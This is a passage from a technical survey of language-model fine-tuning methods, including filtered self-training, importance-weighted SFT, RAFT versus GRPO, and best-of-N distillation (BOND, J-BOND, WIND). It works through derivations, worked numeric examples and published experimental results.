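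The five-answer example shows how far they can drift. The idealized policy has a separate score for each answer and takes very small steps, each using the exact average gradient over fresh samples. Each correct answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most common correct answer gains the most, and its lead makes it gain still faster. The table gives each correct answer's share of all correct output.

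| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit to the original filtered distribution | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Fresh samples at every step, 90 percent accuracy | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| Fresh samples at every step, 99 percent accuracy | 4% | 79% | 17% |

REINFORCE follows the same path as repeated filtering, but at a different speed. The drift in the relative odds of correct answers depends on how the policy is parameterized. An update that raised the log-probabilities of all correct answers equally would preserve those odds.

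"Forward KL" describes only each round's fit to a frozen target. The online process as a whole maximizes the success probability or its logarithm, with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. All policies that are always correct score equally on this objective, so which one training approaches depends on the path it takes.

### The convergence theorem in RL's Razor

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, that path leads to the correct policy nearest the start. Their theorem concerns the alternation

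q_t = the q in P* with the lowest KL(q || π_t),

π_{t+1} = the π in Π with the lowest KL(q_t || π),

where P* is the set of distributions that contain only correct answers, and Π is the set of policies that the model can represent. The first step is filtering, and the second is supervised training to convergence. The theorem states that the policies converge to the member of both sets with the lowest KL(π || π_0), where π_0 is the starting policy.

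The result assumes a finite set of possible answers and at least one representable policy that is always correct. The main statement also requires Π to be convex. The appendix instead requires Π to be an exponential family, meaning that log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing constant. This is a different condition because a mixture of two members of an exponential family usually lies outside the family. Every fit must also be exact, or the errors of all the fits must have a finite sum.

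The earlier toy model, which independently chooses two numbers that should add up to 3, illustrates the result. Suppose each number is either 1 or 2, and the model starts by choosing 1 as the first number 60 percent of the time and 2 as the second number 60 percent of the time. Filtering leaves "1, 2" and "2, 1" in a ratio of 0.36 to 0.16. The best forward-KL fit to these samples raises both probabilities to 0.69. It still covers both correct answers, and 43 percent of its output is wrong. Three more rounds raise the probabilities to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. Every fit still gives some probability to both correct answers, but by the last round the model almost always answers "1, 2", the correct policy nearer to the starting model.

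The same model also shows why the theorem needs care. If it initially chooses 1 and 2 equally often in both positions, filtering keeps the two correct answers in equal numbers, and the best fit is the original policy. Accuracy then stays at 50 percent in every round, though any slight initial preference would break the tie.

A more practical difficulty is that fitting errors can change the limit even when their sum is finite, contrary to the appendix's claim. Suppose the first fit in the five-answer example gives (0.25, 0.40, 0.35, 0, 0) instead of the target (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), a divergence of only 0.007. Every later sample passes the filter, so exact fits from then on leave the policy unchanged. The process therefore ends near the closest correct policy but not at it.

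Policy gradients are further from the assumptions because they take only one step toward each q_t before it changes. With the small steps in the five-answer example, the error rate falls only in proportion to one over the number of steps, so the errors of the successive fits have no finite sum. The policy eventually gives only the second answer. Its divergence from the reference policy is then 1.51, compared with 0.69 for the nearest correct policy. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family. Their theorem applies better to expert iteration with thorough training in each round than to REINFORCE or GRPO.

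### Reweighting old samples

A developer can also move toward reinforcement learning without drawing new samples. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the policy's expected reward as an average over reference samples:

Z_θ(x) = E_{π_ref}[(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) r(x,y)].

This requires that the reference policy can produce every answer that the new policy can. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the probability ratio gives

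Z_θ(x) ≥ E_{π_ref}[r(x,y) (1 + log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))].

Only the log π_θ term in the lower bound on expected reward depends on the policy being trained. With a 0/1 reward, this term is Z(x) times the average log-probability of the accepted answers. Supervised training on those answers maximizes this average, so it also maximizes the lower bound.

Substituting the filtered distribution shows when the bound is tight. The right-hand side equals

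Z(x) [1 + log(1/Z(x)) − KL(π_filt || π_θ)].

At the start, the divergence is log(1/Z(x)), and the bound equals the true success rate. As training raises the probabilities of accepted answers, their ratios move away from 1 and the bound loosens. A policy that fits the target perfectly has an expected reward of 1, but the bound is 0.85 if the reference policy succeeded half the time and 0.33 if it succeeded a tenth of the time.

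A loose bound need not mean a bad policy. The bound from ReST-EM, Z_θ(x) ≥ e^(−KL(π_filt || π_θ)), has the same maximizer and is exact both at the start and at a perfect fit. Supervised training on filtered data does fall short when success depends partly on luck. In an example from Qin and Springenberg, a player chooses between a left lever that gives a reward of 1 half the time and a right lever that always gives 1. The reference policy chooses each lever equally often. The successful attempts contain twice as many right pulls as left ones, so the fitted policy pulls right two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, whereas the best policy always pulls right.

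Importance weights close this gap. Choose any auxiliary distribution q, multiply and divide by it, and apply the same inequality to π_θ/q:

Z_θ(x) ≥ E_{π_ref}[(q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) r(x,y) (1 + log π_θ(y|x) − log q(y|x))].

The bound is exact when q equals the current policy. At that point, the gradient of the weighted supervised loss is the REINFORCE gradient with the sign reversed, because the weights π_θ/π_ref correct for sampling from π_ref instead of the current policy. In the lever example, each update of q acts as another round of filtering. If each fit is exact, the odds of pulling right rise from 2:1 to 4:1 and then 8:1, and the average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and then 0.94.

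The importance weights can have high variance because an answer's weight is the product of its per-token ratios. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore let q lag behind the policy and clip or shrink the weights, which loosens the bound somewhat but makes training more stable. They call the method *importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning*, or iw-SFT.

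They used iw-SFT to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from another model. It reached 66.7 percent on the competition problems of AIME 2024, against 56.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, it reached 64.1 against 60.6 percent, and on MATH500 94.8 against 94.4 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three more solved. They also had no access to the model that wrote the traces, so they used the starting model's probabilities for π_ref. The weights in this experiment therefore differ from those in the derivation, and the results are weak evidence that a tighter bound caused the gains.

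### Weights that feed on themselves

A simpler scheme, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), weights each training example by the current policy's probability for it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that DFT corresponds to choosing q proportional to the product of the accepted-data distribution and the current policy. It also proves that this choice gives a tighter bound than ordinary supervised training does whenever the policy's probabilities for the examples differ.

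The same weights create a feedback loop. In the five-answer example, they change the first target over the correct answers from (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) to about (0.11, 0.53, 0.36). As the policy moves toward this target, the weights grow more unequal and the target moves further. According to Zhu and colleagues, training then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, the policy drifts from the base model, and the bound loosens again. Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), adds a small multiple of KL(π_base || π_θ) to the loss, where π_base is the model before training.

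With 10,000 medical examples, LLaMA-2-7B's average on three benchmarks rose from 31.4 percent to 33.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and 42.0 with ASFT, but fell to 29.2 with DFT. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of KL penalty as ASFT reached only 31.0 percent, so the penalty alone did not produce ASFT's gain. DFT did better with 100,000 medical examples, where it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 38.1 to 35.7 percent, and on mathematics it came close to ASFT in most comparisons. The examples came from existing datasets, not from the model's own filtered samples, so the experiments test the weighting scheme but not repeated self-training. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes the later use of ASFT on a much larger model, with 744 billion parameters.

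### RAFT against GRPO

If a step on accepted answers is a policy-gradient step, filtered fine-tuning on frequently refreshed samples should perform about as well as reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this on mathematics problems. In each iteration, they sampled four answers from the current model for each of 1,024 problems. Their version of RAFT kept the answers with the highest reward, normally the correct ones. RAFT++ also multiplied token gradients by importance ratios, to correct for reusing a batch over several updates, and clipped those ratios to limit each update, as in PPO. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

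| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT matched PPO on the Qwen model. RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping, finished within a point of GRPO on both models. Clipping was essential to the RAFT++ result, since RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

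The course of training differed more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed markedly around iteration 100, and later fell behind. Its entropy dropped much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its accuracy gains slowed once entropy settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on correct answers quickly narrows the policy, leaving it less able to find new solutions, and that negative samples help maintain exploration.

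The gradient identity complicates this explanation because, on fresh samples, subtracting a baseline so that wrong answers get negative weights does not change the expected gradient for a prompt. Negative samples must therefore help in some other way, such as reducing noise, changing the weights of different prompts, or interacting with reused batches and clipping. In one experiment consistent with this, raising only the upper clipping limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, stabilized the entropy of RAFT++ on the LLaMA model and improved its later performance without any negative samples.

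The second experiment removed groups of samples from REINFORCE training with rewards of +1 and −1. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added little. Reinforce-Rej, which drops prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, scored 56.4 percent on the Qwen model and 28.5 percent on LLaMA, about the same as GRPO. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm from all-wrong groups to their high variance and misleading gradients. Much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE thus seems to come from ignoring these groups.

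### Loss of variety over many rounds

Finite samples narrow a policy even when selection no longer favors any answer. Suppose every answer to a prompt passes, and each round fits the model exactly to n fresh samples. Each answer keeps its probability on average, but an answer missing from one round's samples can never return. The expected chance that two independent answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. For the filtered distribution in the five-answer example, this chance starts at 0.64 and falls to 0.33 after ten rounds with 16 samples, or to 0.04 after ten rounds with 4 samples. GRPO avoids this source of drift on solved prompts because it makes no update when all answers in a group are correct, whereas training on accepted answers keeps updating the model. Real models share parameters across prompts and do not fit each round exactly, so the calculation overstates how fast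 they narrow.

Narrowing also occurs without reward. In *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through six generations of fine-tuning on its own documents. Each generation wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. When Mitchell selected the 40 at random, the text became increasingly repetitive. Selecting the documents with the most varied phrasing slowed the decline, and the sixth generation had 42 percent more distinct three-word sequences and a 30 percent larger vocabulary than under random selection. Selecting documents by the uncertainty of the model's token predictions gave no significant benefit on either measure. With only 40 training documents per generation, the rate of decline is weak evidence about larger runs, but the comparison shows that a selection rule can slow narrowing as well as cause it.

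The weighting of prompts also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a 360-million-parameter model on the same school mathematics problems for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, improved single-answer accuracy but sharply reduced pass@k. The method that averages over successes, also with a baseline, learned more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy, and it kept pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run. A method whose positive signal comes only from correct answers can therefore preserve more variety than GRPO, at least when it gives hard prompts more weight.

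Mixing in data from the reference policy limits how much probability any answer can lose. If a fraction m of each round's data is selected samples and the rest is unfiltered samples from the reference policy, an exact fit leaves every answer with at least 1 − m times its reference probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^r still rises above its starting level in such a loop. However, wrong answers also keep at least this much probability, so in the five-answer example with m = 0.5, accuracy cannot exceed 75 percent, however many rounds the developer runs.

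## Best-of-N distillation and BOND's Jeffreys divergence

Choosing the best of N answers improves a model's output without any training, but every request takes N times as much compute. *Best-of-N distillation* moves that extra compute into training. The developer trains the policy to match the best-of-N distribution π_BoN, so that one sample should be as good as the best of N samples from the reference policy. RAFT and Llama 2 did this with supervised training on the highest-reward samples. Several papers from 2024 kept the same target and changed the divergence.

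Best-of-N is a good target for distillation if the aim is to beat the reference policy. A policy's *win rate* is the probability that its answer scores higher than a reference answer to the same prompt. If ties are impossible, a fresh reference answer beats the best of N only when it is the best of all N + 1, so the win rate of best-of-N is N/(N + 1), or 94 percent at N = 16. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest possible win rate at each divergence from the reference policy, and best-of-N comes within one percentage point of it. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7 percent of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6 percent. The same reward is used to select the answers and to compute the win rate, so the result does not show that people would prefer those answers.

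### Supervised training on the winners

When the target is π_BoN, the gradient of the forward KL is −E_{π_BoN}[∇_θ log π_θ(y)]. A supervised step on the highest-reward answer among N samples from the reference policy estimates this gradient, but discards the other N − 1 samples.

Two teams got poor results this way. Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the best of eight answers, and it improved only marginally on the reference policy. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 and could not reach a good trade-off between high reward and low divergence.

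A likely reason is that a winning answer carries little information about why it won. At N = 8, the forward KL at the start of training is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2. The negative log-probability of a whole summary may be 50 or more, so most of each gradient reflects the wording of that one summary. Averaging over many examples removes this noise only slowly.

### Variational best-of-N

Amini and colleagues minimize the reverse KL instead. They call the method *variational best-of-N*, after variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution in the same way. Since π_BoN is the reference policy reweighted by exp((N − 1) r_BoN(y)), where r_BoN is the quantile reward, the gradient is

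∇_θ KL(π_θ || π_BoN) = −(N − 1) E_{π_θ}[(r_BoN(y) − (1/(N − 1)) log [π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)]) ∇_θ log π_θ(y)].

Apart from the factor N − 1, this is the REINFORCE gradient for the reward r_BoN with a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1). Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore fit the policy, and Amini and colleagues used PPO. The samples come from the current policy, so bad answers contribute to the gradient too. An answer at the 10th percentile has a reward of about −2.3, and a median answer about −0.7.

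N enters the gradient only as a coefficient, so raising it requires no extra samples in principle. The developer does need each answer's reward quantile, and can estimate it by comparing the answer with k samples from the reference policy:

p̂_≤(y) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1}^{k} 1[r(y_i) ≤ r(y)].

The indicator 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Amini and colleagues computed such estimates once, before training. On a task with 5,000 prompts, estimates based on 250 samples did not differ significantly from estimates based on 600. At N = 10, even 32 samples gave competitive results.

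Larger values of N need more precise quantile estimates, because the best-of-N probability depends on the quantile raised to the power N − 1. With 16 samples, the estimate for a median answer has a standard error of 0.125. If the estimate is 0.375 instead of 0.5, the answer's implied best-of-8 probability falls by a factor of 7.5, and its best-of-16 probability by a factor of 75. An answer that loses to every sample gets an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a practical version needs smoothing.

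In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They ran each method at many regularization strengths and identified the runs with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Half of these runs used variational best-of-N, 42 percent used direct preference optimization (DPO), and 4 percent used PPO with the ordinary reward. When they ranked runs by average reward instead of win rate, the shares were 50, 10 and 33 percent, respectively. Actual best-of-N sampling outperformed every trained model.

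The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with N = 100 and a separate, larger reward model for evaluation. Variational best-of-N won clearly more often than ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Sampling at temperature 1 draws from the policy that training optimizes, so the advantage appeared only when a lower temperature sharpened both policies. The experiment also tested PPO at only one penalty strength, and a different one might have changed the comparison.

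### Winners plus best-and-worst pairs

Gui and colleagues keep the supervised loss but also make use of a losing answer. Their method, BoNBoN, draws n reference answers to each prompt and keeps the best, y_b, and the worst, y_w. Let g be the change in their log-odds since the start of training:

g = log [π_θ(y_b)/π_θ(y_w)] − log [π_ref(y_b)/π_ref(y_w)].

The loss for one prompt is

−α log π_θ(y_b) + (1 − α)(g − G_n)², with G_n = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

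G_n is the average value of g under the best-of-n distribution. When answers are rare, best-of-n selection multiplies an answer's probability by n p_≤(y)^(n−1), so g equals (n − 1) log [p_≤(y_b)/p_≤(y_w)]. The logarithm of the best answer's quantile averages −1/n, and that of the worst answer's averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). G_n is therefore (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is about 18.1 for n = 8.

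The model learns much faster from the pair loss than from the supervised loss, but the pair loss constrains only the ratio of the best and worst answers' probabilities. Training can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability then tended to go to very long answers. The supervised term prevents this by keeping the best answer likely. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

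The best-of-n distribution minimizes the supervised term but not exactly the pair term, which targets the same gap for every pair, although the BoNBoN paper describes it as minimizing both. Under the true best-of-8 distribution, the gap is about 11 for a pair at the 95th and 20th percentiles and 27 for a pair at the 95th and 2nd. BoNBoN is therefore an approximation even with unlimited data.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on a dialogue task and a summarization task. It balanced win rate against unwanted change better than DPO or IPO, another method that learns from pairs. On the dialogue task, BoNBoN won about 85 percent of comparisons with the reference policy, close to the 89 percent for true best-of-8. DPO and IPO needed much larger changes to reach similar win rates, and in some cases nearly doubled the length of answers. The same reward model was used to label the training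 data and to evaluate the results, so the experiments do not test what happens when the reward is wrong. Amini and colleagues also found a different ranking of methods in their experiments. BoNBoN accounted for only 4 to 7 percent of the best runs on film reviews, and its summaries were competitive only at low temperatures.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, explain what a reward model learns from similar pairs. When each pair is a best-of-N winner and an independent reference answer, the standard reward-model loss recovers log [π_BoN(y)/π_ref(y)], up to a constant. This is N − 1 times the quantile reward, so KL-regularized reinforcement learning with that reward model and β = 1 would target the best-of-N distribution. If the pair is instead the best and worst answers from the same batch, the better answer always wins, so an unrestricted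 model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two indefinitely. BoNBoN avoids this by fixing the gap in advance.

A larger N makes each comparison in such data more clear-cut, but middling answers then appear in fewer comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the bottleneck.

### BOND's weighted sum

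BOND, which Sessa and colleagues introduced in July 2024, minimizes both directions of KL at once. Its objective is a generalized *Jeffreys divergence*,

J_w(π_θ, π_BoN) = (1 − w) KL(π_BoN || π_θ) + w KL(π_θ || π_BoN),

where w lies between 0 and 1. Setting w = 0 gives supervised training on winners, and w = 1 gives the objective of variational best-of-N. The gradient is the same weighted sum of the two gradients above. Each update therefore combines a supervised step on best-of-N samples from the reference policy with a policy-gradient step on samples from the current policy.

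The three-answer example from the start shows that the preferred policy can depend on the weight, and that equal weighting isn't necessarily neutral. At w = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.91 for the concentrated policy and 0.49 for the spread policy, so the spread policy is much closer to the target. The concentrated policy is closer only when w exceeds about 0.91.

Sessa and colleagues first tested the objective on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward came from another T5 model that classifies whether the article supports the summary. They estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt during training and measured both divergences with 32 samples during evaluation. With N = 8, training at w = 0.5 lowered both divergences from the best-of-8 distribution, and neither w = 0 nor w = 1 did this as well. It also raised the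 average log-quantile of the reward about as much as reverse KL alone, while forward KL alone raised it less. The pattern was the same at N = 4 and N = 16.

At convergence, a mixed objective cannot achieve a lower forward KL than training on forward KL alone, because the latter minimizes forward KL directly. Any advantage of the mixture on both measures must therefore come from faster or less noisy optimization. The other two papers' poor results with supervised training on winners fit this explanation.

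Sessa and colleagues also tried replacing the 16 samples with a second language model that learns to predict quantiles. They trained it on one reference sample per prompt, and at N = 8 it gave divergences and quantiles very similar to those from the 16-sample estimate. A learned predictor can share information between similar prompts, while the sampling estimate is computed separately for each prompt.

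### A small N and a moving anchor

BOND still requires a choice of N. A large N magnifies errors in the reward model and in the estimated quantiles, and each supervised example requires N samples. To avoid this, Sessa and colleagues distill the best of a small number n of samples from an *anchor* policy, replace the anchor with the trained policy, and repeat. Because rounds of best-of-n compound, a small n is enough to reach a large effective N.

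The XSum experiments compared iterated runs using n = 2 and n = 4, with a new anchor every 1,000 steps, against runs with N fixed at 4, 8 and 16. All runs used w = 0.5. With a fixed N, the reward leveled off, sooner for smaller N. The iterated runs kept improving, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. But at any given divergence from the reference policy, fixed and iterated runs had essentially the same reward quantiles. Iteration made high values of N practical but did not improve the trade-off between reward and divergence, and the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

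### J-BOND step by step

J-BOND is the practical version of the algorithm, with n = 2. It needs only three answers per prompt in each training step.

1. Draw one answer y from the current policy π_θ and two answers from the anchor π_anchor, which starts as a copy of the reference policy.
2. Take a supervised step on the better of the two anchor answers. This estimates the forward-KL gradient.
3. Give y a reward r_J of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtract log [π_θ(y)/π_anchor(y)] and, optionally, a baseline such as the average over other answers in the batch. Then take a policy-gradient step on y. This estimates the reverse-KL gradient.
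4. Add the gradient of an extra penalty, γ KL(π_θ || π_anchor), to keep each update small.
5. Move the anchor's weights a fraction η of the way toward the policy's weights: θ_anchor ← (1 − η) θ_anchor + η θ. The anchor is then an *exponential moving average* of recent policies.

The supervised gradient has weight 1 − w and the policy gradient has weight w. The extra penalty has the correct sign in the text's objective but the wrong sign in the published pseudocode, where it would push the policy away from the anchor.

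This reward replaces the logarithm of the quantile, which two samples cannot estimate well. If y is at quantile p of the anchor's answers, it scores below both samples with probability (1 − p)², so its average reward is −(1 − p)² log 16. Sessa and colleagues chose the constant so that a median answer's average reward, −(1/4) log 16, equals its log quantile, log 0.5. They also tried a separate reward for answers that scored above only one of the two samples, but saw no gain.

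The approximation is also good away from the median, as the table shows for the case where each answer is rare. The last two columns give the factor by which the target multiplies an answer's probability, first under exact best-of-2 and then under the policy-gradient part of J-BOND.

| Quantile p | Ideal reward log p | Average J-BOND reward | Factor, exact best-of-2 | Factor, J-BOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
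| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0003 | 1.98 | 1.91 |

J-BOND's reward penalizes the very worst answers too little and barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. The second flaw matters less when the anchor moves, because an answer that is excellent relative to one anchor becomes ordinary relative to a later one.

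In the policy-gradient part, the extra penalty in step 4 raises the strength of the KL penalty toward the anchor from 1 to 1 + γ/w. With w = 0.5 and γ = 1, the strength is 3, which corresponds to best-of-1.33 instead of best-of-2. Both penalties pull toward the anchor rather than the original reference policy, so they slow the drift away from the original model but don't limit how far it can go.

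### Results on Gemma models

Sessa and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters as conversational assistants. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared J-BOND with four REINFORCE runs, which used penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE depended heavily on the penalty strength, with lower rewards at stronger penalties. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training while its divergence from the reference policy grew steadily, and it had a higher reward at a given divergence than any REINFORCE run. J-BOND generated three answers per prompt and REINFORCE two, a difference this comparison doesn't account for.

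The table gives the benchmark accuracy in percent of the best checkpoint from each method.

| Benchmark | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The gain on GSM8K is large. A language model also scored the answers against those of three other models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's advantage there was only 0.01 to 0.03 points. These small differences are weak evidence because picking the best checkpoint favors whichever method has more variable results.

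Other runs varied the parts of J-BOND one at a time. Among weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, equal weighting (0.5) gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence. A moving-average anchor with η = 0.02 produced the same reward as an anchor replaced every 50 steps, but with a much smaller divergence. On the 2-billion-parameter model, a faster anchor raised the reward faster. Raising γ from 0 to 2 slowed the policy's movement and improved the trade-off.

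J-BOND also did better than variational best-of-N with N between 4 and 512, but the version tested was not the one Amini and colleagues designed. Estimating quantiles from many samples would have taken too much compute with so many prompts, so Sessa and colleagues used J-BOND's two-sample reward instead. That reward can't distinguish among top answers, which is a serious problem when the anchor is fixed and N is large. At N = 512, the modified method's target has an average quantile of about 0.985, roughly that of best-of-66. The comparison therefore supports the moving anchor more than it supports the Jeffreys divergence.

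None of these experiments directly tests Sessa and colleagues' conjecture that quantile rewards are harder to exploit than ordinary ones. The reward curves come from the same kind of reward model that training optimizes, so a policy that exploited its flaws would also score well. Iteration also raises the cap on how much an overrated answer's probability can grow, from a factor of 2 after one round of best-of-2 to 1,024 after ten exact rounds.

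### Later uses and successors

According to Sessa and colleagues, Google used J-BOND to train its open models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on improved versions of BOND and of two weight-averaging methods, WARM for reward models and WARP for policies. This phase also used distillation from a larger teacher model. Some of the rewards came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems, so by then the method was no longer limited to learned preferences.

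Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, ask where iterated best-of-n training ends. They show that it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that has no better response to itself, in a game where a policy earns the average logarithm of the probability that its answers match or beat its opponent's. If nothing pulls the policy back toward the reference, all probability ends up on the highest-reward answers. If each round mixes in some of the reference policy, the limit satisfies

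π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) q(y)^(1/β),

where q(y) is the quantile of y among the answers of π itself and β is the strength of the pull. This resembles the best-of-N formula, but the standard of comparison rises with the policy. When individual answers are rare, solving the equation gives best-of-N with N = β/(β − 1), for example best-of-2 at β = 2 and best-of-11 at β = 1.1. At β = 1 or below, the effective N grows without bound, so a weak pull toward the reference cannot stop the policy from concentrating on the top answers.

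Yang and colleagues' algorithm, WIND, replaces the logarithm with the win probability. Its equilibrium is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(W(y)/β), where W(y) is the probability that y beats an answer from the equilibrium policy. Since W lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two answers change from their odds under π_ref by at most a factor of e^(1/β), and every answer keeps some probability. The two equilibria approach each other as β goes to zero. For each training example, WIND needs only two answers from the current model and a judgment of which is better. It fits the new log-probabilities by least squares.

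The WIND paper compares WIND with its own variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, an earlier method that also trains a model against itself. All three started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The table gives results after the last round.

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
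| SPPO | 74.9 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.2 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 8.20 |

WIND also took less time, mainly because it generated answers more efficiently. Its MT-Bench conversation score rose from 7.99 to 8.20 over the three rounds, while the J-BOND variant's fell from 7.86 to 7.78. This decline contrasts with the steady gains on Gemma, but those were in the training reward, whereas MT-Bench uses GPT-4 as an outside judge.

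## Variety of correct answers under forward and reverse KL

If a model can represent its target distribution exactly and training succeeds, forward and reverse KL lead to the same policy. Any difference in the variety of correct answers must therefore come from a model that cannot match its target, from training that stops or gets stuck before reaching it, or from different targets.

The filtered distribution is hard to match for a model that writes one token at a time. Let V(h) be the probability that the reference policy, continuing from a partial answer h, ends with an answer that passes the verifier. By Bayes' rule, the filtered distribution chooses the next token t with probability

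π_ref(t|h) × V(h,t) / V(h),

where V(h,t) is the probability of passing after t is added. To reproduce this, a model has to estimate before every token how likely each continuation is to end correctly. A policy that always writes one particular proof only has to predict the next token of that proof. Dymetman cites proofs that for some language models and simple verifiers, no model that generates token by token can match the filtered distribution.

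### An infinite divergence

The filtered distribution gives every wrong answer zero probability. If a policy gives any wrong answer positive probability, its reverse KL to the filtered distribution, KL(π || π_filt), is infinite. Standard language models give every string positive probability, so this divergence is infinite whether a model errs once in a million attempts or almost every time. It therefore cannot guide training towards fewer errors.

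Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by targeting the reward-tilted policy π_β with β above 0, which leaves some probability on wrong answers. Dymetman points out that the forward KL, KL(π_filt || π_β), goes to 0 as β goes to 0, but the reverse KL, KL(π_β || π_filt), is infinite for every β above 0.

Forward KL from the filtered distribution is finite, and it penalizes errors mildly. Write Z_π for the policy's own acceptance rate and π⁺ for the policy conditioned on passing. For a passing answer, π equals Z_π π⁺, so

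KL(π_filt || π) = log(1/Z_π) + KL(π_filt || π⁺).

The first term is the penalty for wrong answers, and the second is the penalty for changing the proportions of correct ones. The first term is only 0.69 for a policy that is wrong half the time.

Reverse KL to the tilted policy penalizes errors much more heavily when β is small. For two policies π and π′,

KL(π || π_β) − KL(π′ || π_β) = (Z_π′ − Z_π)/β + KL(π || π_ref) − KL(π′ || π_ref).

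Dividing by β magnifies the difference in accuracy but not the difference in closeness to the reference policy. So if π′ is more accurate than π, it scores higher on the objective once β is small enough, however much variety it has lost.

Dymetman compares two such policies in his five-answer example, where the filtered distribution is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The first policy, (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042), keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and is right 93 percent of the time. The second, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), nearly always gives the third answer and is right 98 percent of the time. Forward KL from the filtered distribution is 0.07 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so the first is better by that measure. The second policy's accuracy is 0.05 higher, but its divergence from the reference policy is 1.22 rather than 0.44, so the reinforcement learning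 objective is higher for the second policy when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

The filtered distribution would score higher than both at small β because, of all distributions that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference policy. The second policy can score highest only if the model cannot reach the filtered distribution or something close to it.

Developers can have good reason to lower β. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and found that a lower β gave higher accuracy and more stable training. Their penalty used a tempered version of the base model as its reference, and they did not measure variety.

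### The bigram example

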